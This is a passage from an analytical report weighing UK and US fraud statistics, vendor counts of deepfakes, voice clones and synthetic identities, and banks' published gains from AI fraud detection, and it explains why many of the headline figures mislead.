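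Remote banking, which covers theft through online, telephone and mobile banking, followed a different pattern. Losses fell by £39 million, or 27%. Roughly half of that drop came from a 16% fall in attempted value and the other half from better interception, so the 27% figure alone overstates how much the banks' defenses improved. The number of successful thefts rose by 11%, but the average loss fell from about £4,250 to £2,770. UK Finance attributes part of the change to customers moving to mobile banking, where they tend to send smaller amounts.

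A longer series makes the effect of AI harder to see.

| Year | Attempted | Interception rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | £2,507m | 66% | £845m |
| 2019 | £2,652m | 69% | £825m |
| 2020 | £2,400m | 67% | £784m |
| 2021 | £2,096m | 65% | £730m |
| 2022 | £1,895m | 62% | £727m |
| 2023 | £1,961m | 64% | £709m |
| 2024 | £2,254m | 67% | £744m |
| 2025 | £2,384m | 70% | £703m |

The value of attempted fraud rose by 26% between 2022 and 2025, which is consistent with generative AI making attacks cheaper. However, it was higher still in 2018 and 2019, before criminals had these tools, so the recent rise could be a return to pre-pandemic levels. (The 2019 figure includes an unusual £551 million of prevented check fraud, but the 2018 figure does not.) Interception also improved every year after 2022, and losses stayed within a narrow range. Card fraud losses fell from 0.084% of spending in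 2019 to 0.057% in 2025.

The average loss per card fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of card fraud cases reached a record 3.8 million. Cheap automated persuasion could make thefts smaller but more frequent, since many begin with someone persuading a customer to reveal a one-time passcode. But UK Finance credits these passcodes with reducing the average loss. In online and telephone purchases, the average had already fallen from £300 in 2016 to about £180 in 2022.

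The rise in attempts did not continue into 2026. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance figures for the first half of the year, when £343.5 million was lost to unauthorized fraud, 2% less than a year earlier, and £810.5 million was prevented. UK Finance had reported £870 million prevented in the first half of 2025. The value of attempted fraud therefore fell by roughly 5% to 7%, while the share prevented stayed at about 70%.

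These calculations use interception rates that are inflated by retries, and they cannot separate the effect of generative AI from other causes. Banks may have stopped more fraud in 2025 because of predictive models, shared intelligence or stricter payment limits, and UK Finance does not break down the £1.68 billion by cause.

### Impersonation fell while investment scams rose

Losses from authorized fraud, by contrast, rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. UK Finance sorts its eight types of authorized scam by whether the victim paid the person he meant to pay. In *malicious redirection*, the victim means to pay a legitimate person or firm, but a criminal tricks him into paying another account, as when a home buyer sends a deposit to a fake solicitor. In *malicious payee* fraud, the victim pays the person he meant to pay, but that person is a fraudster.

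| Year | Malicious redirection | Malicious payee |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £220m | £201m |
| 2021 | £284m | £299m |
| 2022 | £241m | £245m |
| 2023 | £198m | £262m |
| 2024 | £160m | £324m |
| 2025 | £139m | £437m |

All four types of redirection fraud fell in 2025. Losses fell by 53% for chief executive impersonation, 18% for police or bank impersonation, 4% for false invoices and 1% for other impersonations. All four types of malicious payee fraud reached record highs. Losses rose by 40% to £221.5 million for investment scams, 20% to £118.1 million for purchase scams, 65% to £58.4 million for advance-fee scams and 23% to £39.2 million for romance scams, a combined rise of 35% to £437 million.

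If voice cloning had become a major source of British losses, it should have raised some of the figures that fell. The most direct test is telephone banking, where losses (which count as unauthorized) fell by 53% to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance attributes the fall partly to voice biometrics, software that identifies callers by their voices, which is a check that voice clones are meant to defeat. It adds that fewer customers now bank by telephone.

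The fall in impersonation losses is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who poses as a bank employee does not need a cloned voice, because the victim has never heard the real employee speak. Impersonation of chief executives is a better test, but UK Finance counted only 197 such cases in 2025, with losses of £5.6 million. A single theft as large as the one from Arup would have multiplied that total several times. None of the eight types is specific to fraudsters posing as relatives.

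The decline may also have stopped. Business Quarter's figures for the first half of 2026 cover investment, purchase and advance-fee scams. Subtracting these from the £316 million total leaves about £90 million for romance scams and the four kinds of redirection, the same half-yearly rate as in 2025. Scams that began over telecoms networks accounted for 33% of authorized losses, up from 28% in 2025 but below 45% in 2022. These percentages depend on what victims remember. The share of losses with no known origin rose from 4% in 2022 to 24% in 2025, so some of the apparent fall in telephone scams may reflect missing information.

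The growth in malicious payee fraud is consistent with chatbots helping criminals sustain long conversations. They would most plausibly help with romance scams, which average 9.7 payments per case. But recorded romance cases have risen every year since 2020, and the largest increase, 41%, came in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Investment losses fell in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, and then doubled over the next two years. Criminals may have needed time to learn to use the tools, but the timing does not show that AI caused the growth.

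Much of the increase also came from scams that depend less on long conversations. A purchase scam may need only a false listing and a few messages. UK Finance links the rise in advance-fee scams to deposits for cars and holiday rentals that do not exist, and the rise in investment scams to social media posts that promise large returns. Generative AI can help make those posts, but so can ordinary image-editing software. Across the four types, about three-fifths of the increase came from more cases and the rest from larger losses per case.

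Criminals can also hold more conversations by using more people. The FBI says cryptocurrency investment scams are largely run by organized groups in Southeast Asia that force human trafficking victims to carry them out. If these groups expanded their workforce, losses from investment and romance scams would rise much as they would if the groups bought better chatbots.

### Payee checks and refunds

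Name checks on payments could have produced the British contrast even without AI. The checks, called Confirmation of Payee, can warn a home buyer that an account does not belong to his solicitor, but they are of little use against a sham investment firm that collects money in an account under its own name. UK Finance makes this argument, and the timing supports it. Redirection losses peaked in 2021, after the largest banks had introduced the checks, and fell by 15% in 2022. ChatGPT was not released until 30 November of that year.

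American figures provide a rough comparison, because criminals there can use the same AI models but Britain's payee checks and refund rules do not apply. Among people aged 60 and over who complained to the FBI, losses to government impersonation nearly doubled from $208 million in 2024 to $413 million in 2025, and losses to business email compromise rose by 48% to $568 million. The corresponding types of fraud fell in Britain. This suggests that local defenses reduced British losses and that impersonation is still profitable in general. However, the number of complaints from this age group rose by 37%, and some of that increase may reflect a greater willingness to report.

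No published estimate isolates the effect of the payee checks. Frontier Economics excluded Confirmation of Payee from its evaluation, which covered mandatory reimbursement and the publication of each firm's fraud record.

Two reputable sources also disagree about whether fraud over Faster Payments rose or fell after the reimbursement rule took effect in October 2024. Frontier Economics found that authorized fraud fell by about 21% after the rule began, while UK Finance reports that losses rose by 20% in 2025, to £460.9 million. The Payment Systems Regulator explains that Frontier Economics dated each scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance dates it by when the payment firm closed the claim. UK Finance also includes payments that the rule does not cover, such as those from larger businesses. These differences could account for much of the gap, but nobody has published a reconciliation.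 If AI changed losses by 5% or 10%, the effect would be far too small to detect in figures that differ this much.

Refunds can also raise recorded fraud by giving victims a reason to report it. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) observed that claims increased over the first 13 months of the rule and have been steady since. Recorded cases followed a similar path. UK Finance's totals imply about 111,000 cases in the first half of 2025, 137,000 in the second half and 138,000 in the first half of 2026. Losses were about £258 million, £318 million and £316 million. The 22% annual rise in Business Quarter's report therefore reflects a jump in the second half of 2025, with no growth since, although a flat total could hide some growth if fraud is seasonal. If more victims were coming forward, recorded fraud would be expected to jump and then level off with claims. However, more reports of small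 purchase scams could not alone explain the rise in investment losses.

Refunds might also make customers less careful, which would help fraudsters whether or not they used AI. The regulator sees no sign of this, because firms have rejected only 3% of claims for lack of caution. But firms may apply a strict test before rejecting a claim, so the rate is weak evidence of how carefully customers read warnings when they expect a refund.

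Some fraud may have moved to payments outside the rule, a possibility that Frontier Economics also raises. The rule covers domestic transfers, and losses on international payments rose by 40% in 2025, from £49.9 million to £69.6 million, while the number of such payments doubled. That rise of about £20 million is about a fifth of the total increase in authorized losses, so a shift to international payments cannot explain most of the increase.

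### Old scams in new figures

UK Finance counts a loss when a firm confirms the fraud, and victims of investment or romance scams may take years to realize what has happened. Some of the record losses in 2025 therefore belong to earlier years. UK Finance does not think this delay alone explains the increase. It adds that such scams often start with small payments, which make later, larger ones look less unusual.

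The delay affects any attempt to date AI's influence. If a group started using chatbots for romance scams in early 2025 and its victims typically took 18 months to report, the additional losses would first appear in the figures for late 2026. A rise in the 2025 figures could come from scams that people ran by hand in 2023. Impersonation scams come to light much sooner, often within days, so UK Finance's figures for the two groups of scams reflect activity from different periods.

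Criminals may also have changed their methods because impersonation had become harder. If so, the same improvement in defenses would have caused both the fall in redirection and the rise in malicious payee fraud. Malicious payee losses rose by £113 million in 2025, far more than the £21 million fall in redirection losses. However, a criminal who switches from posing as a bank to selling fake investments may well make more money, because the average investment scam takes about £14,900 and the average police or bank impersonation about £9,200.

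### No interception rate for authorized fraud

UK Finance publishes no prevented total for authorized fraud, so no one can tell how much of its growth comes from changes in attempts and how much from changes in defenses. One difficulty is that a bank often cannot tell what it has prevented. A customer who cancels a payment after seeing a warning may have escaped a scam or may have decided against a legitimate purchase.

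Authorized fraud losses rose from £484.0 million in 2024 to £576.4 million in 2025. The amount of attempted fraud behind these losses depends heavily on the share that banks stopped. The table shows how much fraudsters would have had to attempt in 2025 to produce the actual losses, assuming that banks stopped half of attempted authorized fraud in 2024.

| Assumed interception rate in 2025 | Attempted, 2024 | Attempted, 2025 | Change in attempts |
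|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | £968m | £961m | −1% |
| 50% | £968m | £1,153m | +19% |
| 60% | £968m | £1,441m | +49% |

The same losses could result from worse defenses against a constant threat or from better defenses against a much larger one. Only the second case would suggest that AI had made scams easier to attempt.

Under the Banking Protocol, a scheme in which branch staff call the police when they suspect a scam, banks prevented £58.8 million in losses in 2025. Customers lost £35.8 million in authorized payments made at branches. The two figures do not cover the same frauds, since UK Finance's own example of the scheme involves roofers who took card payments. If they did, the interception rate in branches would be about 62%. Branches account for only 6% of authorized losses.

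BioCatch, a company that sells fraud-detection software, says in its foreword to UK Finance's report that scam attempts rose by 62% in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. Recorded cases rose by only 7%. If both figures were right and covered the same customers, an attempt would have become about a third less likely to succeed. But BioCatch can count only the attempts it detects, so better detection would raise its count even if scammers made no more attempts than before.

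In a UK Finance press release (2026), Kamlesh Harry of the software company Nasdaq Verafin describes the annual figures as a measure of fraudsters' technological advantage and links the surge in authorized fraud to AI. The figures cannot support these claims because they include neither the number of attempts nor the tools criminals used.

### Do other official figures agree?

Investment fraud also accounts for the largest losses in Federal Trade Commission (FTC) data. According to AARP, an organization for older Americans, the FTC recorded $7.9 billion in losses to investment scams in 2025, compared with the FBI's $8.6 billion. The two totals are not fully independent, since a victim can report the same loss to both agencies. UK Finance, whose data come from banks, also ranks investment scams as the costliest type of authorized fraud. Neither the FTC total nor UK Finance's figures separate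 out scams that used AI.

The figures are less consistent on identity fraud. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* that organizations filed more than 220,000 cases with Britain's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, the most ever for that period. Cifas, the fraud-prevention body that published the figures, found that account takeover and identity fraud drove the increase. UK Finance, however, recorded 17% fewer cases of unauthorized fraud in the same six months. In 2025, it had also recorded 10% fewer takeovers of card accounts and 13% fewer card accounts opened with stolen or fake documents.

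The two sources may both be right, because UK Finance counts only cases with a financial loss. If criminals attempted more identity fraud and firms stopped more of it, filings could rise while losses fell. That would fit with generative AI having made false identities cheaper to produce but not yet much more profitable. But identity fraud also affects telephone companies and retailers, whose losses UK Finance does not count, so some of the additional fraud may have happened outside banking.

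Open Banking provides a third British series, which covers payments made through third-party apps. More than two-thirds of its reported cases are authorized fraud. In the first quarter of 2026, fraud became more frequent, but the average loss per case fell to £676. UK Finance's averages for authorized fraud rose in 2025, but the two series can differ because Open Banking covers a small part of the market, and purchases are common in that part. Account providers told Open Banking that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but had not fundamentally changed, and that manipulating customers remained the main method.

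## Security vendors' counts of deepfakes, voice clones and synthetic identities

No official body reliably counts deepfakes, voice clones and synthetic identities, but companies that check identities or screen phone calls try to. Many headlines about deepfake fraud rising by hundreds or thousands of percent come from their figures. These figures are *vendor telemetry*, meaning that each company draws them from its own customers' traffic and decides what to count.

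### How an attempt becomes a statistic

When someone opens a bank account online, a specialist firm often checks their identity for the bank. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or a short video, and the firm's software examines the document, the face and the device. In a *presentation attack*, a fraudster shows the camera something false, such as a printed photo, a mask or a screen. In an *injection attack*, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared image or video straight into the software. The *2026 Identity Fraud Report* from Entrust, which sells these checks, counts three things as deepfakes: AI-generated faces that belong to nobody, face swaps, and still photos that AI has animated.

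Fraudsters do not say which tools they used, so the label is the firm's own judgment, and Entrust's charts therefore show "suspected" rates. Often the firm does not need to know whether a face is synthetic. Smile ID, an African identity-checking company, caught nearly 90% of the fraud it blocked in 2025 through signals from the phone rather than image analysis alone, according to Africa Business' *AI Driving Unprecedented Fraud Scale and Sophistication* (2026). If the "phone" turns out to be a program running on a computer, the firm can reject the applicant without looking closely at the face. Firms can differ on whether to count such an attempt as a deepfake. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) reports that the company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a common set of terms for selfie fraud in September 2026 because firms had so little shared vocabulary.

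The kind of check also affects which fakes a firm finds. When applicants submit a still selfie, the fakes Entrust finds are mostly crude, such as photos of screens. Deepfakes make up a larger share when applicants must move on video. If more banks bought the video check, Entrust's deepfake count would probably rise even if fraudsters didn't change their behavior.

These counts leave out every fake that the software accepts as genuine, and a fraudster who fails ten times may be counted ten times. They also miss frauds in which the identity is real. In coercion, for example, victims pass the check with their own face and documents. Entrust considers this a growing problem that is very hard to quantify. Singal (2026), in *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*, reports that the identity company Socure has also found offenders exploiting genuine identities to get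 past traditional checks.

### Synthetic voices in call centers

The most detailed figures on voices come from Pindrop, which screens calls to the contact centers of banks, insurers and retailers. Its software flags a call as "non-live" if the audio shows signs of synthetic speech or a replayed recording. Pindrop's *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) applies this test to more than 130 million calls from 2024. Non-live calls rose from 0.12% of all calls in the first quarter to 0.28% in the second, 0.92% in the third and 2.11% in the fourth. Over the year, 0.33% of calls were flagged as synthetic speech and 0.61% as replayed recordings, for a total of 0.94%.

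Most of these non-live calls were probably not fraud. Pindrop found fraud of any kind in only one call in 599, or 0.17%, so non-live calls in the last quarter outnumbered all known fraud calls by more than twelve to one. Machine-generated voices, including replays, accounted for 0.90% of confirmed fraud over the year, or about one in 67,000 of all calls. One call in every 106 was non-live, so roughly one non-live call in 630 was part of a confirmed fraud. This estimate is rough because the fraud rate and the non-live rate come from different sets of calls, and some frauds go unconfirmed. Pindrop acknowledges that people with disabilities use synthetic voices and that a television in the background can look like a replay.

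The trend within confirmed fraud is more worrying. In the part of calls that human agents handled, machine-generated speech accounted for less than 0.3% of fraud in each of the first two quarters and 1.95% in the last. This is better evidence of criminal use than the non-live count, but it doesn't isolate voice clones, because it includes fraudsters who type into a ready-made speech synthesizer to hide an accent as well as those who imitate a particular customer.

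Using a broader definition, Pindrop found signs of voice manipulation in 952 (23%) of 4,215 confirmed fraud calls at nine financial institutions. Its definition includes changing the pitch or tone of a live voice, which phone apps can do. Estimates of the share of phone fraud that involves an artificial voice therefore range from under 1% to 23%, depending on the definition and the sample.

Pindrop has also published several growth rates for 2024.

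| Published rise | What it appears to compare |
|---|---|
| 173% | Synthetic calls, from 0.12% to 0.33% of all calls |
| 680% | Non-live calls, from 0.12% to 0.94% of all calls |
| 880% | "Deepfake attacks", with no levels given |
| 1,300% | Deepfake attacks, from one every two days to seven a day |

The 173% looks like a mistake. It is correct only if synthetic speech made up 0.12% of calls in the first quarter, but that was the rate for synthetic and replayed calls combined. The 680%, which Pindrop uses to promote the report, and the 1,300% are both calculated correctly, but they measure different quantities. Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (2026) gives the 880% and cites the 2025 report for it. Comparing the first quarter with the last would give an even larger rise of about 1,660%.

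Pindrop reports that AI fraud rose by 1,210% in 2025 and other fraud by 195%, but does not give the level of either. Its earlier data allow a rough guess. If AI accounted for 1.95% of fraud at the start of 2025, as it had in the last quarter of 2024, then for every 100 frauds at the start of the year, the two or so involving AI would have grown to 26, and the other 98 to 289. AI's share would then be about 8%, and other fraud would have contributed almost nine-tenths of the growth.

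Even the ordinary figure is surprising, because Pindrop had treated a 26% rise in fraud per call in 2024 as steep. The near-tripling a year later could reflect an extraordinary wave of fraud, new customers, more calls or a busy December. Pindrop also uses the AI label more loosely than before. It attributes more than half of the fraud at one American healthcare provider to bots, although its researchers found no traces of speech synthesis in the calls. They inferred automation from commands that sounded scripted, while the background noise suggested a call center.

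### Large percentages from small numbers

A 300% rise can take deepfakes from 0.01% of identity checks to 0.04%, or from 10% to 40%. In a million checks, that means 300 more fakes in the first case and 300,000 more in the second. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI and Deepfake-Powered Fraud Skyrockets Amid Identity Fraud Stagnation* (2025) reported that the steepest national rise in deepfakes recorded by the identity-checking firm Sumsub in 2025 was 2,100%, in the Maldives. In that country of about half a million people, an increase from five cases to 110 would be enough. The Herald Ghana's *Deepfake incidents rise 88% in Nigeria, 74% in Ghana* (2026) reported Sumsub's latest figures, including a 291% rise in Côte d'Ivoire, but a bank cannot tell from growth rates alone which of these countries has the most deepfakes.

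One fast-growing category can also account for most of the growth in a headline figure. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports that the identity-checking firm Shufti projected a 495% rise in deepfake fraud in 2026. The article gives each type's share of the 2025 total and projected growth rates for two of the four types. The combined growth of the other two can be calculated by subtraction.

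| Type of deepfake | Cases per 100 in 2025 | Projected growth | Cases added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made documents | 11.9 | 3,892% | 463 |
| Invented faces | 42.3 | 73% | 31 |
| Live video deepfakes and face swaps | 45.7 | about 2% (implied) | 1 |
| All types | 100 | 495% | 495 |

Documents, the smallest category in 2025, account for 94% of the projected increase. Fake live video and face swaps, which most people probably picture when they read about deepfake fraud, barely grow. The projection might well be right about documents, but it doesn't give banks a reason to buy better video detectors.

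Better detection can inflate these counts, as it can inflate BioCatch's count of scam attempts. In this invented example, fraudsters submit the same number of deepfakes in both years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detection rate | 20% | 80% |
| Deepfakes counted | 200 | 800 |
| Deepfakes missed | 800 | 200 |

The firm could announce a 300% rise in deepfakes in a year when the number it missed fell by three-quarters. Improved detection may also have raised Pindrop's count of synthetic voices. Pindrop used 10 speech synthesizers to train its detector in 2022, 120 in 2023 and 500 in 2024, the year its count rose sharply. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise came from the additional training.

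False alarms distort the count in the other direction. If a detector flags a share *q* of all calls, the true share of synthetic calls is

(q − F) / (D − F),

where D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Take Pindrop's 0.33% and assume that D is 90%. If F is 0.1%, the true share is 0.26%. If F is 0.3%, the true share is only 0.03%. An apparently trivial change in the false-alarm rate thus cuts the estimate by a factor of almost eight. Even the best commercial detectors on the ASVspoof 5 leaderboard had equal error rates above 0.33%. A firm can choose a stricter threshold than that, but its count means little unless it also publishes both error rates for live traffic.

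### Whether the firms agree

Several firms publish the share of identity checks that they consider fraudulent, which should be easier to compare than growth rates.

| Firm | What it measures | Period | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumsub | Identity checks, all sectors | 2024 | 2.6% |
| Entrust | Identity checks, all sectors | 2024 | 3.1% |
| Sumsub | Identity checks, all sectors | 2025 | 2.2% |
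| TransUnion | Attempts to create an account | 2025 | 8.3% |
| Sumsub | Cryptocurrency firms | 2025 | 2.2% |
| Shufti | Cryptocurrency firms | First half of 2026 | 22.5% |

Sumsub and Entrust report fairly similar rates for 2024, both higher than before. The later figures differ much more. The *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) from TransUnion, a large credit bureau, counts "suspected digital fraud", which may be a broader category than failed identity checks. The tenfold gap between the cryptocurrency figures in Sumsub (2025) and Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) is harder to explain. Possible causes include a real rise in the first half of 2026, different clients, and different definitions of fraud.

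A vendor's average rate can change a lot just because its mix of customers changes. Sumsub's rate for 2025 was 1.4% in the United States and 9.7% in Iraq. A firm with half its checks in each country would report 5.6%. If it added American clients until they made up 90% of its checks, its rate would fall to 2.2% without any change in either country. The mix of industries matters too. Cryptocurrency firms accounted for 60% of the deepfakes in Entrust's data, so gaining or losing one large exchange could noticeably change the total. Entrust warns that its data may not represent the wider market, even though they cover more than a billion checks.

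Firms can also seem to disagree when one reports counts and the other reports rates. Smile ID recorded over five times as many fraud attempts at login and other later checks as at account opening, whereas TransUnion found that account opening was the riskiest stage. Both can be true if logins far outnumber applications. For example, if a bank has 1,000 new applications and 100,000 logins, a fraud rate of 8% among applications gives 80 attempts, while a rate of 0.4% among logins gives 400.

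Published figures on deepfakes measure too many different things to compare directly. Entrust links deepfakes to about one in five biometric fraud attempts, meaning attempts to fool the face check. Sumsub reports that deepfakes make up 11% of "first-party" schemes, in which the applicant is the fraudster, but its press release combines customer traffic with an opinion survey, and Sumsub does not say which of them produced this figure. Entrust also reports that the monthly rate of suspected injection attacks, the main route for deepfakes, ranged from 0.10% to 0.37% over two years. The 40% annual rise that Entrust reports would take a rate of 0.20%, for example, to 0.28%, which is eight more attacks per 10,000 checks.

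The firms do agree that AI-made identity documents have recently gone from almost nothing to a measurable share of fakes. Sumsub found that AI-assisted forgeries rose from 0% to 2% of fake documents in 2025, and named ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as tools. Shufti's projection for 2026 is consistent with further growth. Some of the increase could come from new detectors built to look for such documents, but the timing also fits an improvement in the tools, since ChatGPT's image generation got much better in March 2025. In Sumsub's data, AI forgeries would have appeared in only about four of every 10,000 checks even if every fraud attempt in 2025 had involved a fake document. Physical counterfeits were still the most common kind of fake document in Entrust's data, at 47%.

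Growing sophistication is a weaker sign of AI, because an attack can have several steps without using a generative model. Sumsub's headline figure for 2025 is a 180% rise in sophisticated fraud, based on multi-step attacks growing from 10% to 28% of all identity fraud. Since the overall fraud rate fell, the rise per identity check was smaller, about 137%, and simpler attacks fell by about a third. In November 2026, Entrust (2026) reported that "sophisticated" document fraud had grown twentyfold in a year while "advanced" document fraud had tripled. The gap between those two figures suggests that the growth a firm reports depends heavily on where it draws the line between grades of fake.

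### Synthetic identities and the missing victim

Synthetic-identity fraud is even harder to count than deepfakes. The Federal Reserve defines it as combining pieces of personal information to fabricate a person or entity for dishonest gain. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) gives the example of combining a man's license number, a woman's checking account number and a child's Social Security number.

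In a typical scheme, known as *bust-out* fraud, the fraudster opens a credit card in the invented name, spends modestly and pays on time. The lender raises the limit from perhaps $500 to $10,000. The fraudster then spends the whole amount and disappears. To the lender, this looks much like a customer who lost a job and stopped paying. No one calls to dispute the charges, because the account holder does not exist. Unless someone investigates, the lender writes off the debt as an ordinary credit loss, and it never enters the fraud statistics.

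The Boston Fed says synthetic identity fraud has victims, though some people conclude that it doesn't. A child whose Social Security number ends up in a synthetic identity may reach adulthood with a damaged credit record. Older people with good credit scores are also targets, and businesses pass their losses on through higher prices. These victims may learn of the fraud years later or not at all, so few can complain while it is happening.

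Analysts therefore have to infer the total. A credit bureau can search its files for identities that look invented, such as a 40-year-old with no credit history before last year, and add up the credit lenders have extended to them. TransUnion has put American lenders' exposure to synthetic identities at about $3.3 billion. Exposure is money at risk, not money lost. The search will also flag some real people with unusual files, such as recent immigrants, and miss any synthetic identity convincing enough to look real.

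Another method assumes that a certain share of lenders' bad debts came from people who never existed, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If lenders wrote off $50 billion in a year, a share of 5% would give $2.5 billion in synthetic-identity losses, and a share of 20% would give $10 billion. Lenders could test the assumption by choosing 1,000 defaulted accounts at random and checking whether each borrower was real, but this would be slow and would leave some cases unresolved.

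Some often-quoted figures for the United States are much larger, at $30 billion to $35 billion a year. The Boston Fed states that losses passed $35 billion in 2023, but it credits the number to FiVerity, a company that runs an anti-fraud platform, and does not explain how FiVerity calculated it. The figure is therefore a vendor's estimate, even when people cite the Federal Reserve for it.

The $35 billion is more than ten times TransUnion's exposure figure. If both were right and covered the same lending, lenders would lose the full amount at risk about every five weeks, which is not plausible. The figures could be compatible if most of the loss occurred elsewhere, such as in government benefits or business loans, or if the bureau recognized only a small fraction of synthetic borrowers. Nobody can check these explanations without FiVerity's method. The $35 billion also exceeds all the losses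 reported to the FBI in 2025. This does not disprove the figure, since lenders do not normally report bad debts to the FBI, but it is a reason to treat it as a guess.

No published data appear to separate the losses from synthetic identities made with generative models from those made by older means. Vendors also use the term differently. Shufti uses "synthetic identity" to mean an AI-generated face, whatever name goes with it. Sumsub's category "synthetic personal data" covers made-up names, addresses and similar details, which people can invent with or without a language model. It accounted for 15.7% of fraud attempts in the Asia-Pacific region after a 142% rise, according to Tech Edition's *Sumsub reports sharp rise in synthetic personal data fraud in APAC* (2025).

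Even with perfect labels, we could not be sure what AI contributed. The Boston Fed describes how a model might create records of an invented person's parents, which could help the identity pass a check without leaving anything for an image detector to find. Missing that help would understate AI's role. But a fraudster who uses AI to draw a driver's license might otherwise have edited a template in Photoshop, in which case counting the whole loss as AI fraud would overstate AI's role. Fraudsters may also spend years building up an identity's credit, so an identity that defaulted in 2025 may have been created before good image generators existed.

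### What the vendors have to gain

Every firm here sells a defense against the threat it measures, and usually ends its reports by recommending one. This seems to affect their headlines more than their data. Sumsub led with a 180% rise in sophisticated fraud, but the same announcement reported that its overall fraud rate fell. Pindrop promotes rises of several hundred percent, but it also published the quarterly shares and the caveat about harmless calls needed to put those rises in proportion. No public body holds comparable data. Pindrop has audio of the calls, for example, while the FBI relies on victims happening to mention AI.

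Some vendors argue that the danger is exaggerated. *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes* (Koch, 2025) explains why Entrust, where Koch directs applied science, does not expect a "fraud apocalypse". Fraudsters could already download document templates and edit them. AI-made images tend to look too perfect and leave traces in the pixels, and fraudsters usually have to inject them, which gives the firm a chance to notice a tampered device. Koch also argues that fraudsters learn less when a nearly flawless fake is rejected than when a crude one is, because they have little idea what to fix.

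The argument about devices is the most convincing, because it does not depend on recognizing each new image generator, and Smile ID's experience supports it. The claim about traces in the pixels is weaker, because detectors have often failed on fakes from unfamiliar generators and Koch gives no detection or false-alarm rates. A company that sells online identity checks also has a commercial interest in reassuring customers that the checks still work. Koch's history of the problem also shows that growth rates can mislead. Entrust saw its first deepfake in 2021 and a 3,000% increase in 2023. By 2025, according to Entrust's *Identity Fraud Report*, the annual rise in deepfaked selfies had fallen to 58%, but a 58% rise from a large base can add more cases than a 3,000% rise from a small one.

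The firms could resolve much of this uncertainty with data they may already have. Pindrop, for example, could run its current detector on a random sample of calls from each year, so that improvements in the detector could not explain a rise in the share of synthetic voices. Restricting the sample to clients it had throughout the period would remove the effect of new customers. An outside auditor could listen to some of the flagged calls, estimate the false-alarm rate and publish the result without revealing who called.

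## What banks and payment networks report gaining from AI

Payment companies often learn whether a payment was fraudulent because customers dispute it or banks report it, so they are in a good position to measure how well their defenses work. But most of the gains they publish are percentages with no baseline, and most come from predictive models rather than generative AI.

The best-documented claims come from a few organizations. Mastercard (2024) and Visa (2026) sell banks tools that score payments before the money moves. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, announced a fraud model in 2025 trained on tens of billions of transactions. Pay.UK, the operator of Britain's retail payment systems, had several companies test detectors on past bank transfers and published the results in *Pay.UK's fraud detection pilot exceeds expectations detecting over £112m worth of fraud*.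 *Statement of Renata Miskell* (Miskell, 2026), testimony to a congressional subcommittee, describes the US Treasury's use of machine learning to catch stolen and altered government checks.

| Defense | Reported gain | Starting level | False alarms | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard's Decision Intelligence Pro | 20% more fraud detected on average, up to 300% in some instances | Not given | Down by more than 85%, no level given | Sold as generative, used to predict |
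| Stripe's foundation model | 64% higher detection rate for one kind of attack on large businesses | 59% | Not given | Predictive |
| Visa's A2A Protect | 75% more fraud detected in six months | Not given | Over 40% fewer unnecessary alerts | Predictive |
| Pay.UK pilot | 40% of the fraud that banks had missed | Banks' existing systems | Five for each fraud found | Predictive |
| US Treasury check screening | Over $1.9 billion prevented and recovered in two years | $375 million recovered the year before | Not given | Predictive |

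### What a 300% improvement can mean

A 300% rise quadruples the detection rate, so the old rate was at most 25% and may have been far lower. In this invented example, a bank improves its detection of two kinds of fraud.

| Kind of fraud | Cases | Caught before | Caught after | Improvement | Extra cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 100 | 1 | 4 | 300% | 3 |
| Common | 10,000 | 6,000 | 7,200 | 20% | 1,200 |

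Mastercard's average of 20% is much more informative than its maximum. Both figures come from "initial modelling" that Mastercard published before the product was available, so neither measures fraud that banks actually stopped. According to QA Financial's *Mastercard develops GPT-like AI platform to help banks crack down on fraud*, the tool is a recurrent neural network, which reads data in order. Mastercard calls it generative AI, but it gives the bank a risk score.

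Stripe's 64% figure, by contrast, understates the improvement. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, detection rose from 59% to 97%, so the share of attacks that Stripe missed fell by more than nine-tenths, from 41% to 3%. This is probably the most impressive result in the table, but it concerns *card testing*, in which fraudsters try stolen card numbers to see which still work. We can infer little from it about scams in which customers make the payments themselves. Without a false-alarm rate, we also can't tell how many honest purchases the model would block.

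In a later Stripe announcement, *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, Bakouch reports that models customized for individual businesses detect at least 15% more fraud with no increase in false alarms. That is a more useful claim than a larger percentage at an unknown threshold. Bakouch also reports a 71% fall in "suspected fraud" over five months among businesses using four payment methods, but there was no comparison group, so the fall could have other causes.

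Individual banks rarely publish their own results. In its release, Visa promotes a 50% reduction in fraud and 40% fewer unnecessary alerts, results that PaymentsJournal traces to a single European bank. Visa also qualifies the 75% figure, giving it as "up to 75%" in its Singapore release.

Counts of blocked fraud are harder still to interpret. Visa (2025) reported blocking 144% more suspected fraud over the Black Friday weekend than a year earlier, which could mean better detection, more attacks or more shopping. Visa also says its scam team has identified $2.6 billion in attempted fraud since it began just over two years ago, but that is a running total, which can only go up. Losses are a better guide. Visa (2026) reported in its spring threat report that losses tied to *enumeration*, the automated guessing of card details, had fallen by 16% in a year. It also called scams a primary threat.

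### Fraud that banks had already missed

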